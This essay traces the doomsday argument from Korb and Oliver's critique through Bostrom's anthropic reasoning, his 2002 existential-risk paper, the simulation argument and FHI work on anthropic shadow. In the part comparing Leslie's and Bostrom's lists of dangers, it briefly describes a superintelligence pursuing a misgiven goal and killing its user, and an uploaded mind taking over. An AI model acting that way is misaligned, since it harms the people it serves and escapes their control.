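In 1998 Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument* in the philosophy journal Mind. Bostrom answered five of their objections in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, published in the same journal a year later.

Korb and Oliver imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom predicts that the total will be no more than twice their own birth rank. The first 499 people are wrong and the other 501 are right, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replied that this is the boldest prediction a believer would accept at even odds, so it should succeed only about half the time. If everyone predicted a total of at most three times their rank, 667 would be right, and at thirty times, 967 would be. Korb and Oliver responded in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument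 is alive and kicking'* (1999) that a larger population would make the advantage over a coin as small as you like. That is true, but it doesn't count against the method, because predictions made at even odds only need to be right half the time.

Korb and Oliver also thought that a sample of one person was too small to change anyone's mind much, unless the choice of hypotheses was artificially narrow. Bostrom pointed out that someone who learned that their birth rank was 200 billion could rule out every smaller total. This example refutes the general claim, but it uses a high rank, and the doomsday argument needs a low one. How much a low rank matters depends on the prior, and Korb and Oliver had provided a good test. They gave equal probability to every total from 1 billion to 2,048 billion, in steps of a billion, and supposed that you are the 60 billionth person.

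Bostrom noted that in this example the expected population falls from 994 billion to 562 billion, or by over 43%. The fall is actually about 47%, because the expected total before the shift is 1,054 billion, and 994 billion is only the expected number of people still to come. With the same prior, the probability that the total will be 200 billion or less rises from 7% to 34%. Korb and Oliver could still postpone the expected end by extending the range of totals, but anyone could do that with any forecast, and Bostrom remarked that the same method would have relieved worries about the Cuban missile crisis.

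Another objection applied the argument to individual lives. If you number the minutes since you first realised that the argument might apply to your own lifespan, it seems to follow that you will die before you finish reading Korb and Oliver's article. Bostrom replied that your prior probability of dying in the next half hour is tiny, and would still be small even if the argument raised it a lot. He also replied that you know roughly how long other people live, whereas nobody has comparable data for civilisations. Long lives contain more minutes than short ones, so finding yourself in any particular minute is evidence that your life is a long one, and this offsets the evidence from being early in it.

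Korb and Oliver's last objection was that nobody can be a random member of the species, because a person's DNA could not have existed before that of their ancestors. Bostrom answered with a thought experiment of Leslie's. Experimenters plan to rear three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. A woman in the experiment who knows only this should bet that the larger group is female. If everybody bets that the larger group is their own sex, 5,000 people win and three lose, even though their genes determined their sex.

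Throughout the paper, Bostrom uses "the doomsayer" to mean someone who thinks the argument is sound, and he does not claim to be one. He calls the problem of the reference class unsolved and "a serious one for the doomsayer". He thinks a doomsayer doesn't have to believe that the end is near, only that the risk is higher than people had thought. He rebuts bad objections to the argument and invites further work on what, "if anything", is wrong with it.

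### The case for SSA

Bostrom proposed an answer in his doctoral dissertation, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), and developed it further in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The dissertation is mainly about how to reason from evidence subject to an observation selection effect. Two of its nine chapters, or about 40 of its 200 pages, are about the doomsday argument, and two more examine other strange consequences of the same reasoning. Khatchadourian's description of the dissertation as "centered on" the doomsday argument is therefore only partly right.

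To illustrate such an effect, Bostrom imagines people asking every intelligent alien, by telepathy, whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. Every alien would say yes, but people would learn nothing about how easily intelligent life evolves, because planets without it have no one to ask.

Bostrom proposed the self-sampling assumption (SSA) for cases that require numerical probabilities. He supported it with thought experiments, such as one about prisoners in painted cells, and with problems in science. A sufficiently large universe will contain a few freak observers who measure the constants of nature wrongly by accident. SSA lets physicists trust their own measurements because it tells them to reason as if they were random observers, and a random observer is unlikely to be a freak. If Bostrom had dropped SSA to escape the doomsday argument, he would also have lost this reason for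 trusting measurements.

### Adam and Eve

SSA also has consequences that are harder to accept than the doomsday argument. In one case Bostrom published in 2001, Adam and Eve are the only people alive. They know that if Eve conceives a child, God will drive them out of Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent assures them that, given SSA, they can have sex with almost no risk of Eve conceiving.

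Suppose that the ordinary chance of conception is one half, and that a child would eventually lead to a total of 2 billion people. If Eve does not conceive, Adam and Eve are certain to be among the first two humans, because there will never be any others. If she does, the chance that a random human is among the first two is 2 in 2 billion, or one in a billion. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(child | among the first two) = (0.5 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5 × 1),

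which is about one in a billion. The serpent has found an almost perfect contraceptive by counting people who do not exist yet.

In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve can now reliably produce a child, and they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By the same reasoning, Adam can be nearly certain that the deer will come, though Bostrom denied that this would give Adam a reason to believe in paranormal causation. Leslie was prepared to accept such results. For anyone who is not, they are a problem for the doomsday argument, because its calculation has the same structure.

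### From observers to observer-moments

In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom notes that the paradoxes arise only when the rival hypotheses imply different total numbers of observers. These are also the cases in which the choice of reference class affects the answer. To get more control over that choice, he divides observers into observer-moments, short segments of an observer's life. His strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) is that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

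In one thought experiment, the only observer who ever exists is a man with severe amnesia. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and posters in both rooms describe the set-up. At any moment he should be two-thirds confident that he is in Room 1, since two-thirds of his observer-moments occur there. SSA cannot produce this answer, because the man always knows which observer he is and is unsure only about the time.

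Bostrom then returns to the Incubator, the machine that creates people according to a coin toss. In the new version, heads produces one person with a black beard and another with a white beard, in separate rooms. Tails produces only the person with the black beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark, then an hour in the light with a mirror. If each hour of a person's experience counts as one observer-moment, there are four observer-moments on heads and two on tails.

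Suppose the light comes on and you see a black beard. To find the probability of tails, Bostrom takes each possible observer-moment that fits your evidence and divides the prior probability of its world by the number of moments in that world that belong to your reference class. If the class contains every moment, the result is 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 for heads and 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 for tails, so tails is twice as probable. If the class contains only moments in which the observer knows he has a black beard, each world has one such moment, so heads and tails remain equally probable.

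| Reference class | Members if heads | Members if tails | Probability of tails on seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observer-moments | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Only moments that know their beard is black | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

An obvious argument against the narrow class is that, in the dark, you should already think that if your beard is black, tails is twice as likely as heads. When the light shows that your beard is black, you should apparently set the probability of tails at two-thirds. Bostrom replies that you have lost information as well as gained it. In the dark you knew that you were at a moment of ignorance about your beard, and that is no longer true. Since your later evidence is not just your earlier evidence plus the colour of your beard, he thinks you need not carry over the earlier probabilities.

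This has an awkward consequence for betting. In the dark, you should be willing to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $3 on tails, with a refund if your beard is white. If you then see that it is black, you should be willing to sell the ticket for $1.50, losing 50 cents however the coin landed. Bostrom's reply explains why the two judgements can differ, but it does not prevent this loss.

The same move blocks the doomsday argument. People alive now know that, if "long" is true, they live early in human history, and people born a million years from now would know that they do not. If this difference is enough to put them in separate reference classes, the 5% prior does not change, for the same reason as when the class contained only people born in the same century. Adam can likewise leave his descendants' observer-moments out of his class, which removes his reason to expect that Eve will not become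 pregnant.

### How narrow the class can be

The narrowest reference class would contain only observer-moments that you could not tell apart from your own. Bostrom rejects it because it brings back the problem of freak observers. Suppose one theory predicts that most observers see the constants of nature that humans see, and another predicts that only a few freak observers do. The human measurements should favour the first theory. But if the class contains only moments with exactly the same evidence, every moment in it includes those measurements under both theories, so they favour neither.

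A simpler case has three people in separate rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the other, the numbers are reversed. If you have a black beard and started with even odds, you should now be two-thirds confident of the first theory. This reasoning works only if your reference class includes people with white beards, even though you know you are not one of them.

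Bostrom needs a reference class wide enough for cosmology but not so wide that it forces the doomsday conclusion, and he does not fully define one. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's last chapter, he proposes that an application of the theory is generally more rigorous the less it assumes about the reference class. The doomsday argument assumes a good deal. In *Re: The Simulation Argument*, a message distinguishing the two arguments, Bostrom (2001) wrote that the doomsday argument requires observer-moments to share a class even when they can tell themselves apart. But the cosmological cases require this too. His objection must therefore be to the particular differences that the doomsday argument ignores, and a doomsayer can reasonably ask why living late in history should matter more than measuring different constants.

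### Why he did not use SIA

SIA exactly cancels the doomsday shift, so accepting it would have spared Bostrom most of this work. He thought this was almost the only point in its favour. SIA favours hypotheses with large populations, and nothing offsets this when people do not know their birth rank. Suppose a wheel of fortune has a one in a thousand chance of creating a million people and otherwise creates one. Under SIA, somebody who knows only that they exist would have to be 99.9% sure that the wheel had created a million.

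Bostrom makes the same point about physics with the presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to favour the more populous of two physical theories by a trillion to one. Even if the deciding experiment favoured the smaller universe and had only a one in a billion chance of misleading the physicists, the odds under SIA would still be about 1,000 to 1 for the larger one. If an infinite universe were also a possibility, every finite one would have a probability of zero under SIA.

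Bostrom also tried to explain where SIA goes wrong. It would be correct if a messenger had picked somebody at random from all possible people, checked whether that person existed, and reported that they did, when the report could have been that they didn't. But nobody can find out that they do not exist, so Bostrom thinks people should treat themselves as samples from actual observers only.

SIA's defenders mainly reply by siding with the philosopher. Olum (2002), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, used SIA to answer both the doomsday argument and the Adam and Eve cases, and accepted the consequence for physics. This position is at least consistent, and Bostrom has no proof that the philosopher is wrong. He relies on readers finding the philosopher's conclusion absurd, much as critics of the doomsday argument do with its conclusion. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003),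 in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, argued that Olum's defence of SIA failed and that one can consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument.

### The verdict

In chapter 10 Bostrom calls the doomsday argument "inconclusive" and writes that "we are therefore free to reject" it. His reason is that the reference class of all observer-moments leads to implausible results in cases like Adam and Eve, but he adds, "I am not claiming that this reason is conclusive." *Observation Selection Theory* allows anyone willing to accept those results to keep that reference class.

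Bostrom is blunter on the page for *The Doomsday Argument* in his online archive, where he discusses what the result would mean "if it were valid (which I think it is not)" and refers readers to the same chapter. The two statements are compatible, since he thinks the argument fails to establish its conclusion because it depends on a reference class that a rational person may decline to use, as he does. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, his list of publications, he describes the argument as inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

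Rejecting the argument left Bostrom with whatever probability of extinction the ordinary evidence supported, and he did not conclude that humanity was safe. *Anthropic Bias* does not estimate that probability, but a footnote refers readers to a separate 2002 paper for his views on the most likely causes of extinction and how to reduce the risk.

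## Bostrom's 2002 paper defining existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) appeared in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Bostrom had presented an earlier version in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. In 1998 he had written that "every self-respecting transhumanist ought to have an opinion on the doomsday argument". In the 2002 paper he discusses the argument in four sentences and rejects it in the last.

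### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, meaning the owner can recover from it. Genocide is local and terminal, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. Terminal harm either kills its victims or permanently cripples them, so the definition covers lost potential as well as extinction.

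Probability here means the best estimate anyone could make at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as the first man-made existential risk because people did not yet know it was physically impossible.

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four kinds, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman, by which he means having much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. This might happen because civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal and metals, or because a stable world government permanently stops technological progress.

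In a shriek, a posthuman world comes about but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself, take over and impose its own preferences on everybody else. In a whimper, which is slower, a posthuman civilisation evolves until the things people value have almost or entirely disappeared, perhaps because beings that devote no resources to hobbies outcompete those that do.

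Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability". Whether an outcome counts as a shriek depends on what one finds desirable, so two people could agree completely about what will happen and still disagree about the probability of an existential disaster. For example, if a good future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because most of them would be dead by then. Bostrom leaves open whether a good future has to include them.

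### Direct and indirect methods

The paper describes two methods for estimating the chance of reaching a posthuman world. The direct method is to assign a probability to each kind of disaster and subtract the total from one. This works only if the disasters are mutually exclusive, since the probabilities of independent risks do not simply add up. The limitation does not affect the paper, because Bostrom never calculates the total. He ranks the bangs roughly by probability and offers the ranking as a basis for discussion.

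The direct method requires guesses about future technology, such as whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology. The indirect method relies on general features of the world and avoids most of those guesses. Bostrom discusses four kinds of indirect evidence, including the doomsday argument.

Bostrom begins with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life. Some step on the way to a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable, and if that step isn't in humanity's past, it may be in its near future. But several steps in the evolution of life on Earth, such as the appearance of the first self-replicating molecules, could have been improbable enough. Bostrom concludes that the paradox offers at most "subtle hints" about humanity's prospects.

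The paper then turns to observation selection effects, including the doomsday argument. Bostrom writes that the argument "may be theoretically sound", but that some of its "applicability conditions" do not hold, so "applying it to our actual case would be a mistake". He doesn't name the conditions, but refers readers to his article in *Mind* and to *Anthropic Bias*. The article defended the argument against Korb and Oliver without settling what was wrong with it, so his reason is presumably the one in the book, that the argument needs a reference class he declines to use. The phrase "would be a mistake" is firmer than the book's verdict of "inconclusive".

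Bostrom does take another lesson from the theory, which is that life's survival on Earth for billions of years is poor evidence that life is resilient or that disasters are rare. This argument doesn't require anyone to know their birth rank. Suppose that life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves. If there are enough planets for a few to escape, every observer will live on one of those few and will see a long record of survival.

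Bostrom has difficulty applying the lesson to natural hazards. If they often sterilised planets, people might expect to find themselves at a more primitive stage of history than this one. Checking this would require solving the problem of the reference class, and Bostrom admits that this part of the method "doesn't yet exist". He therefore relies on direct considerations when he ranks man-made risks above natural ones. This is a little awkward, because one of those considerations is that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years.

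### The simulation argument

The indirect argument Bostrom relied on most was his own. He circulated a draft in 2001 and published it as *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). He assumes that a computer running a detailed enough simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humanity would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. The numbers he multiplies give a result more than ten times higher, but this hardly matters, since a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second.

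Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become posthuman, only 1% of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. Then f_P × f_I × N is 100, and 99% of people are simulated. To bring the simulated share down to 1%, the product of f_P and f_I would have to fall to about one in 100 million. Since N could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

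1. Almost no civilisations at humanity's level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

The formula only counts people, so Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from that count to what a particular person should believe. If a fraction x of people are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your probability of being simulated should be x. Similarly, if 30% of people carry a DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects, you should be 30% confident that you carry it until somebody tests you.

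The bland principle is another form of self-sampling, and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) Bostrom describes it as a trivial special case of the stronger principle in *Anthropic Bias*. But he denies that anyone who accepts the bland principle must also accept the doomsday argument. Someone using the doomsday argument has to reason as if they might have been anybody in history, even though they know they live in the early twenty-first century. People who wonder whether they are simulated have no comparable information about which group they belong to.

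Another difference is that the bland principle applies only once the simulated fraction is given, so it does not favour worlds with fewer people. The doomsday argument, by contrast, depends entirely on comparing worlds with different numbers of people. The philosopher Peter Lewis, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, also argues that the two arguments differ enough for the simulation argument to succeed and the doomsday argument to fail.

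Bostrom used the simulation argument twice in the 2002 paper. He ranked the shutdown of a simulation third among the bangs, just after nuclear war, and he used the argument as indirect evidence about humanity's prospects. Someone who is sure they are not simulated must accept one of the argument's first two possibilities, which rules out many of the futures transhumanists hoped for. Bostrom considered this pessimistic, but it does not imply early doom. He pointed out in 2003 that humanity could fail to become posthuman and still remain near its present level for a long time, or live on indefinitely in primitive societies.

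In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence "roughly evenly" between the three possibilities. That would give a probability of about one third to the first, that humanity almost certainly never becomes posthuman, which would be an existential disaster by the 2002 definition. The even division does not follow from the argument. The bland principle is about which observer you are, and Bostrom stresses that it does not in general require indifference between rival hypotheses about the world. In 2025 he still wanted to give each possibility some non-negligible probability, but he preferred not to put a number on the chance that people are living in a simulation.

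The last indirect consideration is psychological. Bostrom suspected that people judge how likely a future is by how familiar it is from fiction, and films about humanity suddenly going extinct are rare because they would be dull. Correcting for this "good-story bias" would make the duller disasters seem more likely, and might raise the overall estimate of risk. People also tend to be optimistic about themselves. In one survey, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But Bostrom found the evidence on risk perception ambiguous, and warned that biases about personal risks might not carry over to existential ones.

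### Where the 25% comes from

Bostrom gives his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He says the indirect arguments add important constraints, but he has no room for the details. By his own account, the Fermi paradox provided only hints, the doomsday argument did not apply, and the psychological evidence was ambiguous. That leaves the simulation argument and his survey of particular dangers, which he ranks roughly without giving probabilities, so readers cannot reconstruct the 25% figure from the paper.

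Bostrom's 25% figure probably did not include an unstated doomsday shift. If it had, he would have had to start from a probability of about one in 3,000 before applying the factor of 1,000 from the simple calculation. That is hard to believe of someone who had thought in 1996 that a single malicious AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

Bostrom's figure is close to Leslie's 30%, but they reached their estimates differently. Leslie started at only 5% based on ordinary evidence and raised his estimate to 30% because of the doomsday argument, while Bostrom started at 25% or more. Their starting points differ partly because Bostrom also counted futures in which people survive but lose most of their potential, while Leslie was estimating the risk of extinction.

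The estimates may also cover different periods. Leslie's was for five centuries, and Bostrom's had no time limit, though in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) he restated it as the risk "in this century". A 25% risk spread evenly over five centuries is less than 6% per century, whereas a 25% risk in every century would leave only a 24% chance of surviving all five.

In the same chapter, Bostrom presented his estimate alongside Leslie's, which he described as partly based on the doomsday argument, and the astronomer Martin Rees's view that humanity had no better than an even chance of surviving the century. He conceded that publication bias might explain why these numbers were so alarming, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write about them.

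### Leslie's dangers and Bostrom's

Bostrom cites Leslie's *The End of the World* six times in the 2002 paper, but only once for the doomsday argument. He uses the book mostly for material that doesn't depend on the argument, including the world's stock of plutonium, past mass extinctions, the risk of nuclear war and the ethics of extinction. In a footnote he calls it "excellent" and refers readers to its first two chapters for more detail on some of the bangs. He also thanks Leslie for comments.

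The table compares Bostrom's list with the version of Leslie's that Times Higher Education printed. Leslie grouped dangers by type, so their order does not show how likely he thought each one was.

| Danger | Leslie, 1996 | Bostrom, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Man-made, 3rd | Bangs, 1st (misuse) and 6th (accident) |
| Nuclear war | Recognised, 1st | Bangs, 2nd |
| Shutdown of a simulation | Absent | Bangs, 3rd |
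| Computers or superintelligence | Man-made, 4th | Bangs, 4th, and a shriek |
| Biological warfare and genetic engineering | Recognised, 2nd, and man-made, 2nd | Bangs, 5th |
| Something unforeseen | Last of the natural and man-made lists | Bangs, 7th, and in every other category |
| Physics experiments | Man-made, 6th and 7th | Bangs, 8th |
| Natural disease | Recognised, 7th | Bangs, 9th |
| Asteroids and comets | Natural, 2nd | Bangs, 10th |
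| Greenhouse warming | Recognised, 5th | Bangs, 11th |
| Pollution | Recognised, 6th | Too unlikely as a bang; ecological destruction is a crunch |
| Ozone loss | Recognised, 4th | Endurable |
| Chemical warfare | Recognised, 3rd | Absent |
| Volcanoes, supernovae and other cosmic explosions | Natural, 1st, 4th and 5th | Too unlikely |
| Interstellar cloud, or breakdown of a complex system | Natural, 3rd and 6th | Absent |
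| Failure of some other crucial technology | Man-made, 5th | Absent |
| Unwillingness to rear children | Man-made, 1st | Too unlikely |
| Extraterrestrials | Man-made, 8th | A whimper, in the distant future |
| Religions and philosophies | A separate group | Repressive world governments, as crunches or shrieks |

Most of Leslie's dangers reappear in Bostrom's paper, with more emphasis on nanotechnology. Leslie had thought that nanotechnology was probably two or three centuries from producing "grey goo". Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list. He argued that a self-replicating weapon would be easier to build than a defence against it, and harder to control than a nuclear weapon because it would need no rare isotopes or large factories. Rival states might also feel pressure to strike first. He was less worried about accidents, since engineers could make the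 machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature.

Leslie had worried that AI might lead to information systems breaking down, or to computers replacing people, perhaps with the approval of some AI researchers. Bostrom worried that programmers might mistakenly give a superintelligence the wrong goal. For example, they might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability.

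Bostrom mostly cites technologists and futurists on these two subjects, including Eric Drexler on nanotechnology and Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI. Transhumanists were already discussing both technologies when Bostrom joined them in 1996. The new ranking therefore seems to come more from transhumanism than from anthropic reasoning, except for the simulation shutdown, which came directly from his work on observers.

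Bostrom also left out most of the risks from philosophy that Leslie had listed. He thought it very unlikely that humanity would be persuaded to commit collective suicide. He added that if Schopenhauer was right that it is better not to exist, extinction of that kind should not count as a disaster.

### Concern at 1%

Leslie had used the doomsday argument to persuade people that the risk of extinction was higher than they thought, while Bostrom gave them a reason to care even if it was low. He wrote that even if the probability of an existential disaster were only about 1%, the subject would still deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. With 6 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 60 million deaths, without counting anyone born later. The full doomsday shift would turn 1% into 91%, but the case for studying the risk doesn't depend on that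 increase, whether the starting estimate is 1% or Leslie's own 5%.

Including lost potential makes the stakes larger, but it also makes the case more dependent on disputed values. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential disaster, so in his view a world that gave up dangerous technologies for good would not be safe. Cremer and Kemp later objected to this part of the definition. The size of the loss also depends on how much weight people give the distant future. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom left open how much they should discount it.

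Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Following it requires knowing which disasters are likely and what would prevent them. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be developed before the weapons. He wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because it could help with those defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also suggested more money for tracking asteroids and a public watchdog for dangerous physics experiments. The doomsday argument could not help him choose between these measures, since it gives the same result whatever the cause of extinction. He complained that scholars had written more about how dung flies live than about existential risks, and asked for more research.

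## Anthropic reasoning at the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, three years after calling for more research on existential risk. It was funded by James Martin, a computing author and entrepreneur who also funded the university's James Martin 21st Century School. FHI at first focused mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as whether people should use technology to live longer or think better. Bostrom published a fable against resigning oneself to ageing in 2005 and co-edited the book *Human Enhancement* in 2009.

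According to its own history, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was initially set up for three years but lasted nineteen. Starting in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze its fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI's list of key papers on existential and catastrophic risk includes three about observation selection effects. They develop the point in Bostrom's 2002 paper that life's long survival on Earth is poor evidence that disasters are rare, since nobody would be here to observe the outcome if life had died out.

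### Dating the Earth

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) addressed fears about a new particle collider at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State. Physicists had considered whether it might create a black hole, trigger vacuum decay or produce a "strangelet". Leslie had described the last two accidents. The physicists concluded that if such a disaster were possible, cosmic rays would almost certainly have caused it already.

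Bostrom and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark objected that this reasoning ignored the selection effect. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would find that their own region had always survived.

For black holes and strangelets, researchers can easily avoid the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. If another planet had collapsed, it would have disappeared from view while its gravity still affected its neighbours' orbits, and astronomers see no sign of this. They also see many stars more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to rule out because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another region before it reached them.

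Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay strikes any given region once every τ years on average. The probability that a region survives for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, the formation dates that observers find for their own planets will have a distribution proportional to

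f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

This does not depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, which nobody knows. If it takes a further time s, the chance of surviving both periods is e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ), and the second factor drops out because it is the same whenever the planet formed.

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If τ were a billion years, a planet that formed that late would be about 60 times less likely to last until observers evolved than one that formed after 5 billion years, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed before the Earth. Using an existing model of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

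Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom rounded the stricter limit to one catastrophe per billion years. Since nature produces at least 1,000 times as many of the relevant particle collisions as accelerators do, they put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Tegmark and Bostrom also concluded that such a catastrophe was highly unlikely in the next billion years, but this claim is too strong. If the true rate were at their 99.9% limit, the chance of surviving another billion years would be only about 40%. Over a century, though, the same rate implies a risk of about one in 10 million. The limit covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet and occur at a rate unaffected by human activity, so it does not apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases.

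The method still involves self-sampling, because it treats the Earth as a random draw from all planets with observers. But it doesn't use anyone's birth rank or the number of people yet to be born. Users of the doomsday argument infer danger from having been born early, but Tegmark and Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from the Earth's late formation.

### The anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, worked on a related bias while visiting FHI. His *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues mainly against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life hardly ever appears because the conditions it needs are so unusual. One of these conditions is a history of catastrophes of just the right size. The object that struck the Earth 65 million years ago was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and a much smaller or larger one would probably have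 prevented humans from evolving when they did.

Ćirković replied that observers will always find a history compatible with their own existence, so the Earth's record is a poor guide to whether the planet is exceptional. He thought this was a reason to look for life elsewhere. He also thought the bias mattered for research on human extinction, and referred readers to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he and Bostrom were then editing. The book has chapters by specialists on particular hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and one by Ćirković on observation selection effects.

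Ćirković then developed the idea for risk analysts with Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, another FHI researcher. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), they used the title phrase for the part of a planet's possible history that nobody could observe, because it would have left no observers at the right time. The editors of the journal *Risk Analysis* chose the paper as the best of the year, as Bostrom notes in *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*.

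Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. P is the probability that it happens in a given period, and Q is the probability that humans survive if it does. Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 0.1, and there are 1,000 planets like the Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers also exist on the 500 planets that had no eruption, which makes 550 planets with observers. Only 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was one in two.

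In general, Bayes' theorem gives

P(catastrophe | observers exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happens and observers survive it. The denominator adds the chance, 1 − P, that it never happens. Dividing the true probability P by this result gives the factor by which the true rate exceeds the naive estimate:

P ÷ [PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q.

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the factor is 0.55 ÷ 0.1, or 5.5. It is larger for deadlier catastrophes and for rarer ones.

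| Chance of surviving (Q) | Factor if P = 0.5 | Factor if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99.0 |

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that, for events that would certainly kill everybody, people should have no confidence in estimates based on history. They criticised the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who had argued in 1983 that accelerators were safe partly because the Earth and Moon had survived cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. They thought a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, repeated the mistake. They cited the Tegmark and Bostrom limit as a way to avoid this mistake.

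For other hazards, the practical effect is probably smaller. By the criteria of Ćirković and colleagues, the bias matters only if a hazard could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and researchers estimate that frequency mostly from traces on Earth. Astronomers can now look for asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies, so supervolcanoes are perhaps the clearest case. Ćirković and colleagues also plotted the sizes and ages of known craters and noted that none are both very large and recent. The shadow would produce this pattern, but so would very large impacts being rare. They did not correct the estimate for any particular volcano or asteroid hazard, and said that doing so would need more realistic models.

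### A limit on natural extinction

FHI researchers later used the length of humanity's survival to estimate the risk from all natural causes at once. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did not add up separate hazards because any list might omit unknown ones. In Bostrom's terms this is an indirect method, though it does not use birth rank.

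Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that extinction has a constant annual rate μ, so that the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they regarded higher rates as almost impossible. At an annual risk of one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. Longer survival records put tighter limits on the rate.

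| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes it a one-in-ten event | Annual risk that makes it a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

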